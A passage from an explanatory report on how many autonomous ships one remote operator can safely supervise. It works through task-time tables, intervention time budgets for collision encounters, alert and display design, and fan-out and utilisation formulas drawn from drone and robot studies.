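| Check position, traffic and dashboard | 2 an hour, 1 min each | 6 an hour, 1 min each | Continuous |
| Review a manoeuvre the software proposes | 1 every 4 hours, 4 min | 2 an hour, 3 min each | 6 an hour, 1 min each |
| Answer a radio call | 1 every 4 hours, 2 min | 1 an hour, 2 min | 6 an hour, 1 min each |
| Draft a change of voyage plan for the master | 1 every 12 hours, 12 min | 1 every 4 hours, 8 min | 1 before entry, 10 min |
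| Write reports and log entries | 1 every 4 hours, 2 min | 1 an hour, 2 min | 2 an hour, 2 min each |
| Investigate a minor alert | 1 every 4 hours, 4 min | 1 every 2 hours, 4 min | 1 an hour, 3 min |
| **Routine work per ship** | **6 min an hour** | **20 min an hour** | **The whole hour** |
| Steer the ship or handle a serious fault (not in the total) | 1 a month, 60 min | 1 every 5 days, 30 min | Possible at any entry, until the ship is safe |

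In port, the shorter tasks come up during the continuous watch and take attention away from it, which is a reason to have a second person handle the radio.

The time needed to check one ship is the least certain entry in the table and the one to measure first. Six ships in mid-ocean would take up 36 minutes of each hour if each check took one minute, but the whole hour if it took three. An applicant could enter one minute for a glance at a row of green flags, but a check thorough enough to reveal a false position takes longer.

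### Different limits for the same person

On these figures, an owner might propose six ships per operator in the open ocean, two on a coastal passage and one entering port. Three coastal ships would leave the operator no spare time. Adding up task time in this way can rule out a number of ships, but it cannot show that a number is safe, because it does not account for tasks that arrive at the same time.

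The operator's skill is the same in all three phases, but the work each ship generates changes. A company that advertises "six ships per operator" without naming the phase has therefore left out the most important condition.

If limits vary by phase, the company needs a rule for when one operator's ships are in different phases. Suppose an operator has six ships in the ocean and one of them nears the coast. If the coastal limit of two applies to the whole group, the operator has to give up four ships. It is simpler to transfer the approaching ship to a colleague who handles only coastal traffic. The company should fix the point on the chart by which the transfer must be complete, and decide whether the ship should, for example, slow down or wait offshore if the colleague already has two ships. MacKinnon and colleagues imagined whole centres that specialise in one difficult stretch of water,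 which would extend the same idea.

Fog or a fishing fleet can make an ocean passage as demanding as a coastal one, so the stricter coastal limit should also apply in the open ocean when visibility falls or the number of nearby ships rises past a stated value. Someone must then be available to take over the surplus ships, and bad weather is likely to affect several ships at once.

### Common errors in the specification

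The most common mistake is to count only normal operation. In the table, a serious event on an ocean passage takes an hour and happens once a month per ship. Averaged over the month, it adds only about five seconds to each hour's work, but during the event the operator has no time for any other ship. These events also become more frequent as a fleet grows, and a centre with 90 ships would average three a day.

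Automation makes the average even more misleading. MacKinnon and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation works best when the workload is light and the task routine, and may add to the operator's work when something unfamiliar happens. Routine hours are the easiest to observe, but they are poor evidence of how much work the operator will have in an unfamiliar situation. A specification should therefore list abnormal tasks separately.

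Another mistake is to treat sister ships, which share a design, as identical work. Owners can reasonably argue that an operator who has learned one ship's alarms and handling has learned most of the next one's. Familiarity does matter, since MUNIN's test of remote manoeuvring failed partly because the operators did not know how the ship handled. But sister ships are also easy to confuse, especially when they sail the same route and have the same screens and nearly the same names. Ottesen warns of "carry-over effects", in which an operator mistakenly applies what is true of one ship to another in a similar situation.

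Sister ships also become less alike once they sail. One may be loaded and the other empty, and Kretschmann and colleagues estimated that their bulk carrier presented 617 square metres to a head wind in ballast but 422 when loaded. One may have a faulty radar, or a captain's instruction that doesn't apply to the other. An applicant can fairly claim less training time for a sister ship, but should count its checks, calls and alerts in full.

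The last mistake is to mix engineering and navigation watches. TNO (2019), a Dutch research organisation, explains that these belong to separate departments on a conventional ship. In a Norwegian trial, one chief engineer ashore has been responsible for three ships since February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. That engineer covers power supply, ballast water and deck machinery, as Dry Bulk's *Kongsberg steps towards autonomous vessel operation* describes, but not navigation. The number of ships per person can also differ widely between the two watches, as in MUNIN's plan for one engineer per 30 ships and one navigator per six.

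Even within navigation, different people may monitor and steer a ship. EMSA's *CMOROC Appendix E*, a set of competence tables, assigns monitoring to a remote navigator and direct control to a remote senior navigator. A centre organised this way needs to limit the number of ships per senior navigator as well as per navigator. Otherwise, a takeover may have to wait because the senior navigator is steering another ship.

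A small company may want one person to keep both the engineering and the navigation watch. A light workload on each watch is not enough to justify this, because engineering and navigation problems tend to happen together. When a ship loses its engine in a traffic lane, someone has to restart the engine and someone has to warn the ships behind it. A person keeping both watches should therefore supervise fewer ships than a person keeping either one alone.

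## Checking whether an operator can intervene in time

An operator with only 20 minutes of work an hour can still reach a ship too late. Adding up task times shows whether the work fits into a shift, but an intervention succeeds or fails in the few minutes after something goes wrong. It has to meet this condition:

> time to notice + time to rebuild situational awareness + time to decide + time to send the command + time for the ship to respond < time budget

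The time budget is the time between a warning and the last moment at which action by the ship can still prevent harm. It has to cover both the operator's response and the ship's, because an order has no effect until the ship carries it out. This has to be true for every ship, even if the operator is attending to another one when the warning comes.

### Where the minutes go

Noticing an alert takes a few seconds if the operator is looking at the right screen and trusts the alert. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Man and Persson visited Nordic ferries and shore centres, and 44 professionals took part in their study, 27 of them navigators. One remote operations centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half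 of its alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors. An operator who expects about half of all alarms to be false may finish the current task before checking a new one.

Long quiet periods also make operators slower to notice problems. Ferries on short routes repeat the same 10- to 30-minute crossing all day, and the participants often named boredom and mind wandering as risks of watching these ferries from shore.

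Rebuilding situational awareness is probably the longest part of the sequence and certainly the hardest to predict. People who only watch automation lose the knowledge of a ship's situation that comes from steering it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. This does no harm until the automation meets conditions it cannot handle. Operators may then miss the problem, misread it, or understand it too late. Distance makes this worse because operators ashore lack cues such as the smell of burning insulation. Engineers told Man and Persson that on board they recognise developing faults by odd sounds and smells before any alarm goes off.

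There are few measurements of how long an operator needs to get back into the loop. Porathe asks whether it takes six seconds or six minutes, and thinks minutes more likely for an operator who has been busy with another vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a first experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which suggested that operators would need more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations, and a survey on conventional merchant ships, which pointed to several minutes. The survey's figure includes the walk to the controls, which an operator ashore is usually spared. But unlike an officer on the bridge, an operator ashore may first have to switch attention from another ship.

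When operators switch between ships, they can also carry over assumptions from one ship to the next. The mariners and experts whom Man and Persson interviewed consistently raised this problem, which Ottesen also describes. For example, someone who has just dealt with a ship that had shoals to starboard might hesitate to turn another ship to starboard in open water. This delays the intervention if the operator catches the mistake, and the consequences could be much worse if not.

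An operator takes longer to decide in heavy traffic, and longer still if they want to radio the other ship first. The call may take a minute and go unanswered.

An operator can send a command quickly by typing in a heading for the autopilot to follow, and a link delay of one second then hardly matters. The same delay is a serious problem when steering with a joystick, because the operator is correcting the ship's movement from a picture that is already out of date. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays beyond about a second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. If the link fails altogether, the command never arrives and the ship has to rely on its own fallback.

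The ship's response time runs from the moment it receives the order until it has turned or slowed enough to remove the danger. A small boat may need seconds, and a loaded bulk carrier may need minutes. This is the easiest term to measure because owners can time the manoeuvre at sea. They should time it with the ship both loaded and empty, and use the slower result.

### Two ships closing at 30 knots

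Suppose an autonomous ship and a conventional ship approach each other head-on at 15 knots each. They close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The software alerts the operator when the ships are 6 miles apart, and the company requires its ship to be on a safe new course by the time they are 3 miles apart. The budget is:

> time budget in minutes = 60 × (alert distance − action distance) ÷ closing speed in knots

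In this example, the time available is 60 × (6 − 3) ÷ 30, or 6 minutes. Suppose the operator takes half a minute to notice the alert, 2 minutes to understand the situation, 1 minute to decide and half a minute to send the order, and the ship then takes 1 minute to turn. That adds up to 5 minutes, which leaves 1 minute to spare. These times are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

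An operator supervising only this ship can manage that. But if the operator first needs 2 minutes to finish with another ship, the sequence takes 7 minutes, and the ships are 2.5 miles apart when the turn takes effect. At this speed they would still be 5 minutes from meeting, but the delay has used up part of the margin the company decided it needed.

The minute left over is the most useful result of the calculation because it is the longest the operator can stay busy elsewhere after the alert sounds. The table shows how this spare time changes with the alert distance and the ship's response, if the operator's part still takes 4 minutes. A negative figure means that even an operator with nothing else to do would be late.

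| Alert distance | Time budget | Ship responds in 1 min | Ship responds in 2 min | Ship responds in 4 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 4 min | −1 min | −2 min | −4 min |
| 6 miles | 6 min | 1 min | 0 | −2 min |
| 7 miles | 8 min | 3 min | 2 min | 0 |
| 8 miles | 10 min | 5 min | 4 min | 2 min |

A ship that responds slowly needs an earlier alert than one that responds quickly on the same route. If an owner replaces a ship that responds in one minute with one that takes four, the same operator needs 1.5 miles more warning to have the same time to spare. A span of control that an authority approved for the old ship does not automatically hold for the new one.

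The closing speed matters just as much. If the other ship is a fast ferry doing 35 knots, the two close at 50 knots and the time available falls from 6 minutes to 3.6. If the autonomous ship is overtaking a vessel that is 5 knots slower, the same three miles take 36 minutes. A fixed alert distance therefore gives the operator far too little time in some encounters and more than enough in others. It is better to trigger the alert when a set amount of time remains.

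The calculation also covers two alerts at the same moment. The operator spends 4 minutes on ship A and then starts on ship B, which needs 5 more minutes, including its turn. Ship B therefore needs a budget of at least 9 minutes, which means an alert at 7.5 miles. If the operator stays with ship A to make sure that it turns, the alert distance for B rises to 8 miles. A third ship would need an alert at 9.5 miles, or at 10.5 miles if the operator stays to confirm the turns of both earlier ships. These distances can be used to check whether the operator could cope with simultaneous alerts, but how often alerts coincide is a separate calculation.

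### When no alarm sounds

The example so far is a handover, which starts with an alert. In a takeover there is no alert, perhaps because a sensor has failed and the software has not detected the danger, so the time to notice depends on when the operator next looks at the ship.

Suppose the danger first becomes visible at 6 miles. The operator's remaining steps and the ship's turn take 4.5 minutes, so the operator has to spot the danger within 1.5 minutes. In the sample task table for a coastal passage, the operator checks each ship every 10 minutes. If the danger is equally likely to appear at any time between two checks, the chance that the next check comes within 1.5 minutes is 15 per cent.

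The example shows why a company should not rely on occasional checks to catch what the software misses in traffic, even though many dangers are visible earlier than in this example and an operator who suspects trouble will look more often. The company can equip the ship with a second, independent detector that raises its own alert, so that the operator has to notice fewer failures unaided. Or it can have the operator watch the ship continuously in such waters, which leaves little attention for any other ship.

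In a handover, the automation may alert the operator only after it has exhausted its options, when most of the time available to intervene has gone. Porathe insists that it should never "give up and hand the ship over to an unprepared operator". An applicant should be able to show how early the software detects that it has no solution, since this determines the alert distance in the calculation.

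### What the collision rules add

The 3-mile line in the example is the company's choice. The collision regulations set no distance and require only that action be "early and substantial" (quoted in Porathe).

The time budget should end where good seamanship requires the turn, even if the autonomous ship could still turn clear later. If it could do so at 1 mile, the company could move the action distance from 3 miles to 1 and enlarge the budget from 6 minutes to 10 without improving anything. The operator could then finish with another ship and still meet the condition on paper. But a turn at 1 mile, two minutes before the ships meet, would not be early, and the other ship's officer would probably have acted by then, perhaps in a way that conflicts with the turn. An authority that reviews such a calculation should check the action distance first.

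The rules also stop an operator from always acting as soon as possible. When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other (the stand-on vessel) must at first keep its course and speed. The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes apparent that the other is not giving way, and must act when the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. An operator supervising the stand-on vessel might understand the situation at 5 miles, have to hold back until 4, and need to act by 3. At a closing speed of 30 knots, this leaves two minutes to act. That is too short for an operator who has spent the waiting time on another ship and has to work out the situation again, so the waiting time is part of the job even though the operator gives no orders during it.

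### An average is not enough

Most research on how quickly people take over from automation concerns cars. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. These times do not apply to ships, but several of the other findings probably do.

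Liang and colleagues time a takeover until the driver's first conscious input, such as a deliberate turn of the wheel, rather than until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Reaching for the controls is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in easy and hard situations. The equivalent measure in a remote operations centre is the time until the operator's first considered order. A centre that stops timing when the operator clicks "take control" will underestimate the takeover time because it leaves out the time the operator spends thinking.

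Takeover times are also skewed, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow. If the sequence, including the ship's turn, took 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 10 minutes in ten drills, the average would be 5 minutes, which fits the 6-minute budget, but the ship would have turned too late in two of them. A company should therefore decide what share of cases it is prepared to miss, which has to be very small for collisions, and plan for the time that covers the rest. It would need far more than ten drills to establish that time.

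Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, but they generally perform better. When time is short, they tend to overreact. An operator given 15 minutes in a drill may therefore take longer to respond, but make a better decision, than the same operator given 6 minutes. Drills should give operators the same amount of time they would have in service.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, and adjusting both to the driver and the situation. In the ship example, the buffer was one minute. A driver's buffer mostly covers slowness and surprise. An operator with several ships needs a larger one, because they may also use it up on another ship before starting on this one.

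### Warning the operator earlier

The simplest way to meet the condition is to sound the alert sooner. At a closing speed of 30 knots, each extra nautical mile of warning gives the operator two more minutes.

Alerting the operator early leads to unnecessary calls, because many encounters resolve themselves. At 12 miles the two ships in the example are 24 minutes from meeting, and either may turn for an unrelated reason before then. If the software calls the operator to every such encounter, the operator will learn that most calls need no action. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. They also found that once a driver has enough time, adding more improves safety very little. Early alerts are meant to allow for delays in the operator's response, but each unnecessary call takes an operator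 with four ships away from the other three, which can cause further delays.

A company can soften this trade-off by notifying the operator of an encounter before asking for action. At 10 miles, the screen might show that an encounter is developing and that the software will probably handle it. The operator can then look when convenient and start rebuilding situational awareness before any demand for action at 6 or 7 miles.

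Alert times could also depend on the operator's availability. Porathe describes "operator readiness levels", which would be scheduled across a shift, each with its own maximum response time. The automation would adapt its behaviour to the expected response time. In the example, a ship could alert a free operator at 6 miles, and an operator who may need 2 minutes to finish another task at 7 miles. The idea depends on the system detecting what the operator is actually doing, because an operator scheduled as available may be on the telephone.

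The ship can also gain time by manoeuvring. If the autonomous ship in the example halved its speed instantly, the closing speed would fall to 22.5 knots and the budget would grow from 6 minutes to 8. A real ship takes a while to slow down, so the gain would be smaller.

*Foundation models on the bridge* tests a more elaborate version for harbour craft. When a fast detector finds something unusual, a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together) chooses a cautious movement from a short list of paths over open water, or holds the vessel still, until a person takes over. The system is meant for hazards that must be interpreted as well as detected, such as a ship on fire or a flag that signals divers in the water. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones. In a trial on the water, an operator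 could override the movement with a joystick. A ten-second delay is acceptable when minutes are available, but the trial vessel could stop and hold its position. A large ship at 15 knots has no comparably safe way to wait for an operator.

### Putting the right information on the screen

Engineers told Man and Persson that a blackout on one hybrid ferry could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An operator supervising several ships from a ROC would have to work out which ship had the problem and then which alarms mattered. The MASS Code calls for sorting alerts by ship, but this helps only with the first task. The system should also group alarms that have a common cause, so that the operator sees one line reading "ship B: blackout" and can open the rest when needed.

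Grouping by ship also makes carry-over less likely, especially if each ship keeps a fixed place on the screen and its name stays next to every control. But it carries a risk, because a rule that hides minor alarms may hide the first sign of a serious fault. A system that discarded alarms once they had cleared would have hidden all 18 of the Viking Sky's low-oil alarms, while one that counted them could have shown a single line with the number 18.

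For an operator who arrives cold, Porathe sketches a "quickly getting into the loop" display. It contains only what a person needs in the first moments:

- an icon of the situation, such as a ship on the port bow that should give way, drawn as it would look from the bridge
- a countdown to the moment when the ship will act by itself
- the weather, the visibility and whether it is dark
- the software's analysis, with the collision rule that applies and the manoeuvre it proposes
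- alternative actions that the operator can choose with a click

The countdown is the best of these ideas because it shows how much time the operator has left to intervene. An operator with calls from two ships can see which will run out of time first, which is not necessarily the one that called first. However, as Porathe acknowledges, the software has to interpret the situation correctly before it can summarise it. A false satellite position would produce a clear but wrong summary, so a camera or radar picture should appear next to it, even though this gives the operator more to look at.

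Porathe proposed his display as a concept and did not test it in his paper. Petermann tested a different aid, described in *Maritime head-up display (mHUD)* (accepted July 2025). It is a ring two metres across with two rows of small lights, which can indicate land, shallow water, buoys or traffic when visibility is poor. Twelve navigation students tried it in a bridge simulator, and it substantially improved their situational awareness. The design is also intended for ROCs, but the students did not have to work out which of several ships the lights referred to.

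Giving operators ashore the same equipment as a ship's bridge does not solve the problem either. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 study by Man and colleagues in which participants remotely monitored six cargo ships. Using charts, radar and cameras not adapted for use ashore, they had poorer situational awareness, decided more slowly and relied more on the automation. The review found only eight empirical studies that met its criteria, so designers have little evidence to work from.

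### Software that shows its reasoning

An operator who sees only "turn 30 degrees to starboard" has to work out the reasons for the turn before agreeing to it. The operator might decide sooner if the software showed those reasons. Researchers use "transparency" to mean showing what the software perceives and plans, and "explainability" to mean also showing why.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) explain a proposed manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. Their software scores every possible manoeuvre by adding up penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaches of the collision rules, and departures from the planned course and speed. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it finds the penalty on which the proposal beats the alternative by the most and translates it into terms a navigator uses, such as the closest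 distance to the other ship.

In an invented example, the software gives keeping course a penalty of 40 for collision risk and 0 for leaving the route, and gives a turn to starboard penalties of 5 and 10. It chooses the turn because the total penalty is 15 rather than 40. The explanation would mention the collision risk, where the turn is better by 35, but omit the penalty for leaving the route, where the turn is worse. This keeps the text short, but the explanation only ever gives reasons for the software's choice, and an operator looking for a mistake would want the strongest reason against it.

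Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the manoeuvre the software proposed. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, in which two ships approached head-on. The officers wanted to talk to the other ships and depart from a collision-avoidance rule. No explanation of how the software rated manoeuvres could have replaced that conversation, so the time allowed for such an encounter has to include it.

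The officers generally liked the explanations, but their answers suggested that reading them added to the workload. One ignored the text in a simple encounter because the planned track on the map was enough, while another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were nearby. Jose and colleagues conclude that showing explanations on demand may be best. Their experiment could not establish whether explanations save time, because the officers could pause and rewind the video and the simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat. One officer suggested that comparing manoeuvres would be more valuable on large ships, where each choice has greater consequences.

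*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed a larger group of 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They judged a clear encounter and a crowded one from chart images, first alone and then with an assistant's recommendation and the factors behind it. Their typical response to positive statements about trusting the assistant was a neutral 3 on a five-point scale, and they mostly disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change, since the assistant was always right and they mostly were too. The survey therefore measured mariners' opinions of such a tool but didn't test whether it would help someone who had misread the situation.

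*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator experiments in which students and licensed navigators used a display with added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen. But the layers did not improve every part of situational awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If operators watch the software's forecast instead of forming their own, showing more of its reasoning may worsen the out-of-the-loop problem it is meant to reduce.

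The older experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), is the most useful for a time budget because it measured how long navigators took to understand the software's decisions and plans. In it, 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency, meaning how much the display showed about the software. Greater transparency improved their situational awareness without increasing their mental workload, and it helped them understand the software's reasoning even in complex traffic. But they took longer to understand its decisions and plans when the display included that reasoning. Complex traffic also slowed them down, whatever the display showed.

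The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that the design work for the display included observing and interviewing 11 navigators and developing the screens with five. The extra time is therefore probably not just a result of poorly designed screens, since operators also need time to read the reasons. In the collision example, an explanation that takes half a minute to read and understand takes half of the operator's spare minute.

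A sensible display shows the planned manoeuvre and the time remaining immediately, and the reasons for the manoeuvre when the operator asks for them. Operators can study the reasons in quiet periods to learn how the software behaves and where it tends to be wrong. They may then need to read less when called to intervene.

This also limits clutter, though there are reasons to add more to the display. The officers in the experiment by Jose and colleagues were unsure whether it gave them enough information to decide, and it lacked features navigators expect, such as an electronic chart, radar plotting and live video. Each addition is reasonable for someone studying one ship, but together they can obscure the two or three facts that a newly arrived operator needs. In an earlier simulator study, Madsen and colleagues drew the suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line on a second electronic chart,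 a familiar format for navigators that radar clutter does not affect.

### Decision support and the habit of agreeing

Transparent software explains a decision, and decision support goes further by proposing an action for the operator to approve. In the collision example, it might cut the time for deciding and sending the order from 90 seconds to 30. That would double the spare time from one minute to two, exactly enough to finish with the other ship. Some evidence suggests that such support matters most when time is short. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a controlled study in which operators did worse with 20 seconds to respond than with 60, and the lack of decision support made the effect worse.

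Operators may save time by not thinking. A click takes a second whether or not the operator has understood the situation, so a centre that measures only response times will record an unthinking click as excellent performance. One of Jirak and colleagues' respondents feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Respondents also pointed out that faulty sensors or jammed satellite signals would make the recommendations wrong. An operator who has stopped thinking is least useful when that happens.

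Too little trust is also a problem, because an operator who works out every manoeuvre from scratch saves no time by using the software. The company needs operators who accept good proposals quickly and catch bad ones. Neither Jose and colleagues nor Jirak and colleagues set out to test whether operators catch bad proposals. The survey contained no deliberately wrong advice, and the officers' software was given the exact positions of the other vessels.

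An applicant who claims that decision support shortens the sequence should therefore report both how long operators take to approve a correct proposal and how long they take to recognise and replace a wrong one. The time budget has to cover the longer of the two, because operators do not know in advance whether a proposal is correct.

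## Calculating how many ships one operator's attention can cover

An operator who can deal with any one ship in time may still be busy with another when that ship needs attention. How often this happens depends on how many ships the operator supervises, how often each one needs attention and how long it needs it for. Robotics researchers have a simple formula that uses the last two quantities to calculate how many vehicles one person can handle. The result is an upper limit, and for ships it is so high that it rules out almost no realistic number.

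### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working properly while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. "Fan-out" is the number of robots one person can keep going by moving from one to the next:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

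Suppose a robot runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. While it runs, the operator can help four other robots for 5 minutes each, then return to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore cover five robots, which is 20 divided by 5, plus one for the first robot.

A ship's neglect time is how long it can run safely unattended. If each ship needs the operator for 30 minutes once a day, its neglect time is 23.5 hours, and the fan-out, or the number of ships one operator can cover, is 23.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 48. Covering all 48 would require the operator to work around the clock, with each ship needing attention just as the operator finished with the previous one.

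*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different version, dividing the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator is attending to it. If it stands still, the "plus one" disappears, which would matter for a fan-out of two but hardly for one of 48.

They tested their version on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people at a time raced for prize money, each with 18 robots available, and the researchers measured the average number of robots active. With the most capable type of robot, the average was 5.1 in a maze where obstacles filled 35 per cent of the space and 9.1 where they filled 22 per cent. A smaller display, on which people had to scroll to see the whole maze, lowered the average in the more crowded maze from 5.1 to 4.0. Faster robots also lowered the average,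 because they ran into trouble sooner. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to the vehicle, place and screen for which it was measured.

The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone in a maze and timing how long it kept going. The times were far longer than in practice, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and did not trust it with distant goals. Similarly, a ship's neglect time is shorter than the time its software can run unaided, unless operators actually leave it alone for that long.

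Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots. It includes looking over all the robots to choose one, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. An owner who times an operator with one ship and uses that time to calculate how many ships the operator can supervise will get too high a number, because the operator never had to choose a ship or switch between ships.

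### Adding the time a vehicle waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended the formula to include the time a drone spends waiting for help:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. (The time the operator spends thinking about the problem is already part of the interaction time.)

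To measure these waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, with 7 unexpected changes of plan in one and 13 in the other. The software gave them one of four levels of help, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

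Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by nobody noticing the problem averaged 264 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent even for the system that acted by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with other levels of help.

A less automated version, which predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, caused the most trouble. The designers meant the feature to reduce overload, but operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed attention. Software that predicts when several ships will need attention could cause the same problem in an onshore centre.

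Only three people in the experiment used each version, and everyone supervised four drones, so it did not show how many drones would make performance collapse. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. The formula is also circular because waiting time depends on the number of vehicles, so waits measured with four drones are too short for a calculation about eight.

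If each ship in the example waits 30 minutes on average before the operator starts on it, the fan-out falls from 48 to 24. The formula counts waiting only as lost capacity. This is reasonable for a robot in a maze, which loses only time while it stands still, but a ship with a steering fault could run aground well before the 30 minutes are up.

### The drone and missile experiments

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, collected the largest number of vehicles that one person had managed in each of several earlier studies:

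| Simulated vehicles | Most vehicles per operator | What the operator still did |
|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance drones | 1, or 2 with an autopilot or automatic alerts | Navigated, watched the sensors, or both |
| Drones in two related studies | 4 | Approved or vetoed the software's plans |
| Combat drones that proposed targets and routes | 4 | Accepted, rejected or replaced each proposal |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | 5 | Changed plans, and approved or chose actions |
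| Munitions that search an area for targets | 8 | Set high-level goals |
| Cruise missiles | 12 | Redirected missiles to new targets |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | 11 | Kept the aircraft apart |

Operators managed more vehicles when the automation did more of the work. In every study, it handled the basic flying. Operators who also had to approve plans managed four or five vehicles, and the figures of eight and twelve come from studies of vehicles that navigated entirely by themselves. All the studies took place in simulators, and most relied on an expert observer to judge whether performance was acceptable instead of measuring it objectively.

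Several of the figures are weaker than they appear. The figure of five combat drones came from a model that used experimental data from two sources, and one of them, an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, always used four drones. The same model gave a best number of two to four when it included the cost of fuel, delays and missed targets. The figure of eight munitions depended on automation that was not yet in operation.

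The figure of twelve missiles has better support. In that experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks, and their situational awareness and three measures of their performance were significantly worse with 16. The limit for that task was therefore between 12 and 16. But the missiles flew fast and in one direction, with little time or fuel for anything beyond a change of target, and the operators didn't have to bring them back undamaged. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that one operator can safely supervise even two ships.

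Other drone studies distinguish monitoring drones from controlling them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could monitor the technical condition of up to 15 drones but control the missions of no more than three. Better displays improved performance but didn't change the usual number of drones much. A company that shows one operator monitoring 15 ships has therefore demonstrated only the easier of the two tasks.

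*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports that participants found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder, mainly because of interactions between drones, which it describes as growing exponentially. If the interactions are between pairs, the growth is quadratic rather than exponential, from 3 pairs among three drones to 15 among six. Ships scattered over an ocean rarely affect each other, but ships from one fleet approaching the same harbour at once would.

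### What the 70 per cent limit can catch

Utilisation is the share of a shift that an operator spends on tasks that demand action. The missile experiment suggested that performance falls significantly when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and that this threshold might apply to other kinds of work. Cummings and Mitchell cite the limit from earlier studies and did not test it.

A ship that needs the operator for 30 minutes a day takes up 2.1 per cent of the operator's time, so the 70 per cent limit would allow 33 ships, which is hardly more useful than 48. However, Cummings and Mitchell count perceiving and thinking as busy time, so a fair comparison has to include routine checks. Checking six ships on the sample ocean passage took 36 minutes of every hour, or 60 per cent. Adding each ship's 30 minutes a day would bring the total to 72.5 per cent, just over the limit.

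The threshold is a reasonable way to reject a plan with too much routine work, but it is not a target, and some evidence supports staying well below it. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators with several robots, and their agent-based simulation suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

### How often the operator is already busy

Suppose one operator supervises six ships, each of which still needs 30 minutes of attention a day. Excluding routine checks, the ships take up 3 hours out of 24, a utilisation of 12.5 per cent. An owner could cite the other 21 hours as a reason to give the operator more ships.

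From the point of view of one ship, things look different. When ship A calls, the operator may be dealing with any of the other five, which together take up 2.5 hours of the day. If A is equally likely to call at any moment, the chance that it finds the operator busy is 2.5 ÷ 24, or about 10 per cent. In general, for N ships:

> chance that the operator is busy = (N − 1) × demands per ship per hour × handling time in hours

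With six ships, the chance that a demand arrives while the operator is busy with another ship is 5 × 1/24 × 0.5, or 10.4 per cent. The six ships make 6 × 365 = 2,190 demands a year, so about 228 of them overlap in this way. This count is for one continuously staffed seat in the centre, across all the operators who work there. With three ships, the chance is about 4 per cent, which gives 46 overlapping demands a year.

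| Ships per operator | Utilisation | Demands that find the operator busy | Overlaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 15 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 46 |
| 4 | 8.3% | 6.3% | 91 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 10.4% | 228 |
| 12 | 25.0% | 22.9% | 1,004 |

Utilisation grows in proportion to the number of ships, N, but overlaps grow in proportion to N(N − 1), because any of the N ships can call while the operator is busy with one of the other N − 1. Going from three ships to six doubles utilisation and multiplies overlaps by five.

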